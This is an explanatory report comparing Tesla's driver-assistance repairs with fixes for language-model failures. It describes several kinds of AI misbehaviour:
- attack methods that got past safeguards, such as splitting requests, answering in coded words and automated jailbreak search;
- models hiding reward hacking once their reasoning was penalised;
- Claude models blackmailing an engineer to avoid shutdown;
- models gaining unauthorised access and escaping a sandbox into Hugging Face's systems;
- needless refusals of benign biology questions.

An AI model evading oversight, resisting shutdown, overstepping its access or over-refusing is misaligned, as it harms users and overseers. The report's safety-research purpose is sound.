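In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model fail. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it for refusing example requests. These examples can cover only a small part of what the model understands, because it learned language from far more text, and more varied text. It may therefore understand a dangerous request in a form it never learned to refuse. Early Autopilot had a similar gap because its camera system was trained to recognise vehicles mainly from pictures of their rears.

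A jailbreak is an input in the gap between what a model can understand and what its refusal training covers. A filter blocks only the inputs that match it and leaves the rest of the gap unchanged. Training the model on the jailbreak closes the gap for that input and perhaps for others like it. A more capable model can understand more kinds of input than its predecessor, so the gap may widen again unless refusal training expands to cover them.

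Someone who gets a refusal can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others. Someone who tries fifty times then has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a patch halved the chance per attempt, a developer who measured success per attempt would report a 50 percent improvement, but someone who tried fifty times would still have about a 40 percent chance of getting through.

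Training on a single jailbreak may still affect how a model responds to other prompts. The goblin habit spread well beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it, and a habit of refusing can also spread, which is useful for other jailbreaks but not for harmless questions. Developers can check for both effects by testing the model on held-out jailbreaks and on harmless requests with similar wording. Testing plain requests separately from disguised ones also helps. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage of its safeguards against misuse separately from their resistance to jailbreaks. Because patches for known jailbreaks leave many others unaddressed, developers have also turned to trained classifiers and to training on general principles.

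### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might alter a program so that it passes the tests without working. The obvious fix is to penalise shortcuts during training.

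In October 2026 Google described what happened in a small training run, not part of any production model, when such a penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a set of forum posts.

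During training, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who tracked only the terms in the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

These percentages are shares of all shortcuts, and the total probably grew too. If it rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. That is a much smaller drop than 61 percent, so the model may have kept mentioning many of its shortcuts in fewer or milder words.

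In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although a single pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

The penalty made the visible sign of the fault rarer, but the fault itself apparently became more common. Tesla's attention test has much the same problem when drivers learn to nudge the wheel whenever a warning flashes. Google's penalty also made later failures harder to find, because engineers who rely on the model's written reasoning would now miss more than a third of the shortcuts instead of about a ninth. Exempting the reasoning from the penalty keeps it useful for finding shortcuts, but engineers still need another way to stop the model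 from taking them.

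## Attempts to fix whole classes of language-model failure

A repair that covers a whole class of failures should also work on cases that weren't used to develop it. Developers of language models can test this fairly easily by leaving some jailbreaks, or some kinds of misbehaviour, out of the training and trying the repaired model on them afterwards.

### Making a thousand jailbreaks out of one

Attackers had publicly broken many defences within hours of their release, so in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave up on stopping every jailbreak and tried to learn more from each one that a developer catches.

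A language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes new prompts that use the same strategy to ask for other forbidden things. The team generated 1,000 of these prompts per strategy. It then trained a classifier, a model that sorts requests into allowed and blocked, on these prompts and an equal number of harmless requests. It set the classifier's threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged, so that the classifier could not improve by blocking more of everything. In tests, refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

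The experiment used six known strategies, such as writing requests in a cipher or leading a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns. Peng and colleagues trained the classifier using one real example of each strategy and applied it to three models, including GPT-4o. They then tested it on new requests that used the same strategies, and separately on altered versions of the strategies. For example, after training it on Caesar ciphers and numeric character codes, they tested it on requests in Morse code.

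The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6 percent on the familiar versions and by 93.6 percent on the altered ones, so by this measure nearly all of the benefit carried over. But the altered attacks kept 6.4 percent of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4 percent that the familiar ones kept, and this difference matters when an attacker keeps trying. If an attack originally worked half the time, the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts would now be about 10 percent with the familiar version and 80 percent with the altered one.

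How well a repair generalizes also depends on how engineers use the examples. The team fed the same jailbreaks to a program that wrote text patterns to block. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but their effectiveness fell much more than the trained classifier's on altered attacks. Without the imitations, the trained classifier let through 12 percent of attacks, averaged across the familiar and altered sets, compared with about 1.3 percent when it had all 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy.

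The altered attacks all used the same six strategies, so the experiment does not show how the classifier would handle a seventh. Training it on five of the strategies and testing it on the sixth would have been a harder test.

Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. Their approach suits failures that do little harm individually. It is a poor defence if a single answer could do serious damage, because the developer can learn from that answer only after someone has received it.

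### Filters trained from written rules

Engineers can train Anthropic's constitutional classifiers before anyone attacks, because training starts from a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this list a "constitution". The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

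A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Engineers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold.

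The main target is the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't check whether an answer is right. If someone has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer to each of ten questions, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is about 0.6 percent, provided the questions are independent. This reasoning is weaker if the person can find the missing steps elsewhere.

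Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it and offering up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The strongest methods mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by drawing out very long answers that earned marks through their length.

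One report did seem to succeed, but the cause was a bug outside the classifiers. The system kept showing up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype was also far from usable because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic.

A second version ran on a smaller model and used a much longer list of permitted content. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques they had kept out of the training data. Claude blocked 14 percent of these without the classifiers and over 95 percent with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

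This is better evidence of a general fix than the Morse-code test, because some of the held-out jailbreaks were entirely new. However, the held-out jailbreaks all targeted ten chemical-weapons questions chosen in advance, and the set of attacks was fixed, whereas a human attacker would adapt when the defence changed.

### Requests and answers that look harmless separately

People did adapt, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the earlier classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, such as a long computer program, and have the model put them together. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had read the request. These attacks could work because each classifier checked only the request or only the response, and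 either could look harmless on its own.

Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker, because it answers less well when it also has to solve riddles. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent normally, 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under another. The wide gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, who think attackers can probably find others that lower the score less.

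The repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. It took 50 percent more compute to run, so the team put a lighter check in front of it. In the final version, that check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it handles text). The model produces these anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines their scores. This works well partly because the two tend to miss different jailbreaks.

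Training the probe raises a problem of timing. Engineers label whole conversations as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to judge them while they are still going on. If half of the conversations with a certain harmless opening later turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards an estimate of 50 percent throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the tokens unequally:

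loss = Σₜ wₜ · C(y, pₜ), with wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ e^(zₖ/τ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the probe's estimated probability of harm at token t, and C is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y. The probe computes pₜ from the score zₜ, which is averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is a constant that the team set to 1. A token where the probe estimates a 98 percent chance of harm gets about 2,400 times the weight of one where it estimates 2 percent. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm receives a large one.

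The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in its training data, and only about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. The team then paid people to attack the complete systems. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Extra computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Ordinary requests refused |
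|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less than the earlier one. It is less certain that it is more robust, because serious jailbreaks were so rare. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large would still occur about 15 percent of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, and a difference this large from the earlier system would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Even this comparison is rough, because the team changed some of the questions and payments between rounds.

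Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme did not find one for the version with the small classifier either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and what the researchers call substantial effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the outside groups that attacked versions of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many hours its experts needed.

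Anthropic has since automated some of this work. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it wanted an internal method that would find at least as many important jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. It compared an automated system with bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. A developer with such a tool can find and fix many weaknesses before an outsider reports them, but attackers can build similar tools.

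### Refused biology questions and unfiltered traffic

An average refusal rate does not show which requests a system refuses. A system that refuses 0.05 percent of requests could be refusing every question on a subject that makes up one request in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary requests, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

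SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports an outside test of models from ten developers, run repeatedly in October and early November 2026. The test has 542 prompts written by specialists, ranging from benign biology to the most dangerous topics. Most models' scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the benign prompts until early November, when its score jumped to about 57 percent. That model often refused benign biology prompts, though the scores do not show whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusals.

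A filter also protects only the traffic that goes through it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were off in contractors' conversations for 11 months. A better classifier would not have protected those conversations. Like the 128-token bug, this was a failure of the surrounding system, and a block rate measured in the laboratory would not include it.

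### Training a model on reasons

Filters can stop a harmful answer, but they don't change the model's tendency to produce it. Anthropic had to address such a tendency after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in invented workplace dilemmas. In one, the engineer responsible for a model's impending shutdown was having an affair, and some models threatened to expose it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools. The researchers compared several ways of closing the gap, mostly by further training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples.

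The direct method was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on transcripts in which it behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the transcripts also included good reasons for behaving well. To get such transcripts, the team added instructions about honesty and human oversight when generating them, then removed the instructions before training.

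Another dataset moved the dilemma to the user. Someone asks for advice because they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model only has to give a thoughtful reply. Claude wrote these replies and then revised each one to fit the relevant part of its own constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. (It is a different document from the classifiers' list of content.)

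The table shows how often the models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
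| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision | not stated | 19% |

The larger set of similar dilemmas and the advice look equally good in this table. But the team also ran automated audits, which check for a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues regard training on similar dilemmas as risky because it removes the failure from the test that would have revealed it and leaves the broader problem in place.

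Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the similar dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the newer training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the experiments but does not prove that the newer training caused the difference.

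The researchers think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. The last row of the table partly supports this. Unrevised advice did hardly better than no further training, so the subject matter alone wasn't enough. Revising the replies made the difference, but it may have improved them in several ways at once. Giving reasons also can't be the whole explanation, because the better sets of similar dilemmas included reasons too and apparently did not help in the audits. Variety, or simply distance from the test, may matter as much.

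### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suggest another explanation for the bad behaviour. When safety training does not cover a situation, a model may fall back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes much science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

Before the chat training, the team tried to change those patterns by training models on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. That rate is still high, but the improvement came from text that did not resemble the test.

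The benefit also lasted through later training. The researchers trained four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the versions previously trained on the documents still did better on the dilemmas, on questions about the constitution and in a light version of the audits. In a simpler change, the researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved slightly faster, although the exercises never required the tools.

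The evidence is weakened by the researchers having tried many datasets and used the dilemmas to choose among them. After enough rounds, a test is no longer fully held out, even if nobody trains on it. The audits are better evidence, but they also cover a finite list of failures. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim their methods would prevent reward hacking.

### Ten failures and automated researchers

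*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports held-out tests on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The researchers had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for a fix. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, checked its scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again. The researchers rejected any method that made the model much worse at general tasks.

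The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one family of jailbreaks.

If agents can find broad repairs this cheaply, developers have less reason to settle for patching a failure with a line in the system prompt. But somebody had already described each of the ten failures well enough to build a benchmark for it, so the method offers less help with the unreported failures that make up a heavy tail. Anthropic adds that the study did not test whether the gains last through the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that commercial models usually undergo.

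### Lindsey's doubts and the incidents of 2026

Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), is less optimistic about training. Lindsey wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

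This can be reconciled with *Teaching Claude Why*. The direct training in that study failed to carry over, as Lindsey would expect. The datasets that did carry over were the best of many, and Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the best methods they had found, whereas Lindsey is describing what often happens. A developer who picks the first plausible dataset will probably get the result Lindsey describes.

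Events outside the laboratory also give some reason for doubt. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the newer training on every production model since Opus 4.5. That summer, it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the first three incidents they had internet access only because of a configuration error.

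Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The workplace dilemmas were designed to detect something close to the second fault. Training nearly eliminated it in those dilemmas but evidently did not eliminate it in cybersecurity work. Without a count of similar tests, the four incidents can't show how common it was there.

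Lindsey's team now focuses more on catching misbehaviour that training fails to remove. It wants to inspect models' activations directly, because their written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

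## Where the comparison between cars and language models holds

The comparison rests on a four-step argument: a failure attracts attention, the company aims its repair at what people saw, the cause remains, and similar failures happen in situations the repair does not cover.

### Testing the four steps

The step about attention is easy to confirm. A Tesla that crashes into the side of a fire truck makes the news, and so does a chatbot that praises Hitler. The failures people hear about are a biased sample in both fields, but probably more so for language models. A serious crash leaves a wrecked car and usually a police report, while the user may be the only person who ever sees a bad answer in a private chat.

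Some repairs address more than the failure people saw. Tesla's emergency-light update and xAI's edits to Grok's prompt were narrow, but the 2023 Autopilot recall changed how the system monitored drivers, regardless of the obstacle, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model altogether. Companies seem to patch narrowly when they are in a hurry, and some later make a broader repair.

Researchers can more easily establish whether the cause of a failure remains in a language model, because they can retrain the model in several ways and compare the results. With cars, outsiders have to infer the cause from crashes. Anthropic ran such a comparison with its workplace dilemmas and found that training on similar dilemmas left other misbehaviour unchanged. In June 2026 Willison quoted researchers who had found a cause for prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or document takes over a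 model that reads it. The cause is "role confusion", their term for a model attributing text to the wrong source. The researchers expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until developers fix this confusion.

Some causes of driver-assistance crashes have no equivalent in language models. Low sun can wash out a camera image before any software processes it, whereas a language model receives its text exactly as someone typed it. The parts of Tesla's record that concern glare, or radar that can't distinguish a bridge from a truck, therefore provide little evidence about language models.

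Failures recurred in both fields, but recurrence alone is weak evidence, since a repair that prevents nine failures in ten still leaves one. A recurrence is more informative when the new failure clearly has the same cause. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test of their hacking ability and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to OpenAI, the models reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier points out that the test's instructions can now rule out stealing the answers. But instructions in human language never specify a goal completely, so a model may find another unwelcome way to reach it.

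### Who has compared them

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made the comparison in a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cummings argued that driving software and ChatGPT work on the same principles, because both use statistics to predict the next steering input or the next word. Both can also react to changes that shouldn't matter. A car may behave differently on the same road when the sun's angle changes, and a chatbot may answer differently when a user reorders the words of a question. Cummings thought the stakes differed, since a language model "may give you nonsense" while a car can kill. That contrast looks dated now that language models can break into another company's servers.

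The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a similar warning from driverless cars the same year, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*. Nobody can list every odd thing that happens on a road, and Marcus expected the same problem in medicine and other critical uses of machine learning.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is more hopeful about patching. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described progress as a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as going from 90 percent to 99 percent. His team got through two or three nines in five years. He expects AI products to need the same process, with many pockets of behaviour to patch along the way.

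The claim that each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is more optimistic than Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound, under which each tenfold cut in the guaranteed failure rate takes ten times as much driving. Both can be true if the fleet grows tenfold for each nine, so that collecting the miles takes no longer than before, or if engineers find some general fixes along the way.

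Patel objected that self-driving took so long largely because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models now have from the start. If a person waves traffic round an obstacle, a modern model needs no special training to understand the gesture. Deploying AI in a new kind of work might then be like moving a working robotaxi to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because language models still have many gaps and software engineering is much broader than driving.

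Patel's objection is good, but it mainly concerns how many separate patches a model will need. A model that understands more situations should fail by accident in fewer of them, but it won't necessarily be harder to misuse.

### People who look for the next weakness

Suppose a system has ten equally common weaknesses. In a car, road conditions trigger them by chance, so a perfect patch for one prevents a tenth of the failures. An attacker who knows all ten weaknesses in a language model will switch to another after each patch, so the developer gains nothing until it has patched them all. Real attackers don't know every weakness, so each patch slows them down somewhat, but it still helps less against them than it would on the road.

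Attackers can also search for jailbreaks quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security, describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The method refines an attack automatically, using only whether the guarded system refuses or accepts each attempt. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

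This difference doesn't apply to every language model failure. Nobody was attacking ChatGPT when it flattered its users or mentioned goblins, and patching faults like those works the same way as it does for cars. Reward hacking is an intermediate case. Training rewards any shortcut that scores well, so when engineers penalise one, training may strengthen another.

Emergency vehicles don't change their behaviour to defeat Tesla's software, although drivers who nudge the wheel to satisfy its attention test do something similar.

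### What a watching driver changes

In the crash-rate formula, sᵢ is the chance that the driver responds in time when the car does not. For a chatbot that answers its users directly, the equivalent is often close to zero. Few users can check a medical answer, and in a jailbreak the user wants the model to fail.

When s is zero, there is no supervision left to lose, so growing trust can't cancel the benefit of a patch as it can in a car. But nobody catches the failures the patch doesn't cover, so general fixes matter more. Developers also lose a source of warnings. When a driver takes over in time, the car can record a failure that hurt nobody, whereas a user who believes a wrong answer gives no such signal.

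Some uses of language models resemble Level 2 driving. A programmer who reviews code a model wrote before running it is the last safeguard, and will be tempted to review less carefully as the code improves.

### What developers have to report

NHTSA has a rule on recall notices for over-the-air updates, but no comparable rule covers changes to language models. Developers have to report some kinds of incidents, and the reporting rules vary by place.

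| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | A safety defect, including one that an update has mitigated | 5 working days | NHTSA and the public |
| California, since January 2026 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm involving an advanced model, or certain deception of its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials or the police |
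| New York, from January 2027 | Nearly the same events | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger | State officials or the police |
| European Union | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU AI Office and sometimes national authorities |

Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that US federal law imposes no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has caused no concrete harm. Rules that apply to companies generally cover some cases. For example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors.

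In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The task force then put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The practices that federal agencies published the next day are voluntary.

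The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. State officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but in the text of the law that exclusion applies only to models that deceive their developer. The other reporting categories require injury, death or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the breach.

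New York's law uses nearly the same definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

European law comes closer to a recall. It requires developers to report "possible corrective measures" along with the incident (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A code of practice, summarised by Mondaq, sets the reporting deadlines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand corrections and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that this breach was reportable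 but that future ones may not be.

A model developer can therefore make the equivalent of Tesla's emergency-light update without telling anyone, provided no reportable incident has occurred. It then faces less outside pressure to make a more general fix. But the stronger duty on carmakers has produced little public evidence that their remedies prevent crashes.

### Rerunning a prompt and reconstructing a crash

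A developer can run the same failed prompt on the old and new versions of a model as many times as it likes. It needs to do so more than once, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. If the prompt still causes a failure 5 percent of the time, a single rerun will show no failure 19 times out of 20. The developer needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

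Engineers can't rerun a crash, so they have to feed new software the recorded sensor data, if the car saved any, to learn what it would have done. The recording stops being accurate once the new software brakes, because the car would then be in a different place and the driver might have reacted differently. Engineers have to simulate everything after that point.

This advantage shrinks when a model acts on its own. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions, stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's network. Investigators can't reproduce that by pasting in a prompt. They would have to rebuild the systems as they were at the time or work from logs, as crash investigators do. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, accordingly recommends that regulators specify which data developers must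 keep.

### What would show that a fix is general

The easiest evidence to gather is a replay of past failures, which gives an upper estimate of how many the fix could have prevented. NHTSA asked for a replay for the emergency-light update in October 2021, but none is public. The replay for the visibility warning showed a possible effect in three of nine crashes. Even a perfect replay shows only that a fix covers the failures engineers already knew about.

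A held-out test has to supply the rest. One simple measure is

transfer = fall in held-out failures / fall in targeted failures

with both falls in percent. A pure patch scores 0, and a fix that works equally well on cases it wasn't designed for scores 1. Rapid response, the defence that trains on imitations of a single jailbreak, scores 93.6/99.6, or 0.94. The score depends on how different the held-out cases are, so testers should choose them before they see the fix. CNAS proposes something similar for serious jailbreaks: government agencies would reproduce the attack and its variants and try them on other companies' models too. No public figures would allow anyone to calculate the score for any of Tesla's updates.

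A fix also has to work in ordinary use, and checking this requires comparing failure rates per mile or per query before and after the fix. Smaller improvements take more failures to detect. The table assumes equal mileage before and after, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True cut in the failure rate | Failures needed in the "before" period |
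|---|---|
| 50% | about 46 |
| 25% | about 220 |
| 10% | about 1,500 |
| 5% | about 6,100 |

NHTSA found 211 frontal-plane crashes in more than five years. If the emergency-light update cut such crashes by 5 percent, a generous estimate, the drop would be too small to detect in the totals, even with perfect mileage data. Counting only crashes at emergency scenes would help, because the update should have a larger effect on those. But with 16 such crashes before the update and equal mileage afterward, only a cut of about three-quarters would likely be detectable.

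Language-model developers can get these numbers much faster. If a model fails 5 percent of the prompts in a test, about 900 prompts will produce 46 failures, and running them might take minutes. A failure that occurs once in a million real conversations will occur about 46 times in 46 million. A popular chatbot can have that many conversations, but the 46 failures are difficult to recognise among them.

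Finally, someone has to check for new faults. In May 2022 NHTSA wrote to Tesla that it had received 758 complaints from Model 3 and Model Y owners about phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. Tesla had changed both its sensors and its software in the previous year. The complaints don't show whether either change was responsible or how common the problem was. The equivalent for language models is needless refusals, which Anthropic accepted when it released Claude Fable 5 with deliberately cautious safeguards in June 2026.

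### Crash data that depends on airbags

Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only when an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian fires. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. The share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla misses may be lower than 82 percent, because many happen at motorway speeds, where airbags are more likely to deploy, and Tesla can learn of others from owners or the police. Nobody has published the true share.

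Some severe crashes are also missing from the data, because a car can transmit crash data only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives the impact. NHTSA's investigators found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no such transmission.

Counting only crashes that set off airbags can make a repair look better than it is. Suppose an update slows cars before impact but prevents none of 100 crashes, and the number that set off airbags falls from 60 to 30. Tesla's automatic data would then show half as many crashes. The update would still help, since slower crashes do less harm, but less than the data suggest. The emergency-light update works by slowing the car, so its data could easily have this flaw. Tesla's published crash rates, with and without Autopilot, also typically count only crashes that set off airbags.

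Most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked learn about crashes mainly from customers' claims. Tesla's data are probably more complete than theirs, so NHTSA declined to compare manufacturers by report counts alone.

Measuring a fix for glare also depends on labelling which crashes happened in glare and whether FSD was on. NHTSA believes that the labelling limits Tesla described in the 2026 visibility investigation may have caused under-reporting during parts of the period. If the labelling improved partway through, recorded crashes would rise even if the roads were no more dangerous, and a repair released at the same time would seem to have failed.

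### Incident data on language models

Companies that run chatbots can log every conversation, so in principle they could have better data than any carmaker. But they still need to know which conversations went wrong, and a jailbreak that gets past a classifier is also missing from the classifier's count. This is worse than the airbag problem, because an airbag doesn't become less likely to fire when the driving software makes a mistake.

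Outside reports could fill some of the gap, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how hard it is to submit one. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the route is a bounty programme whose participants may not discuss their findings without permission, even after a fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

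Developers also grade the severity of reports about their own models, usually by unpublished criteria. They have a reason to grade low, because a record of known dangers could help someone suing them. After the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that requires no secrecy agreement, and published a severity scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

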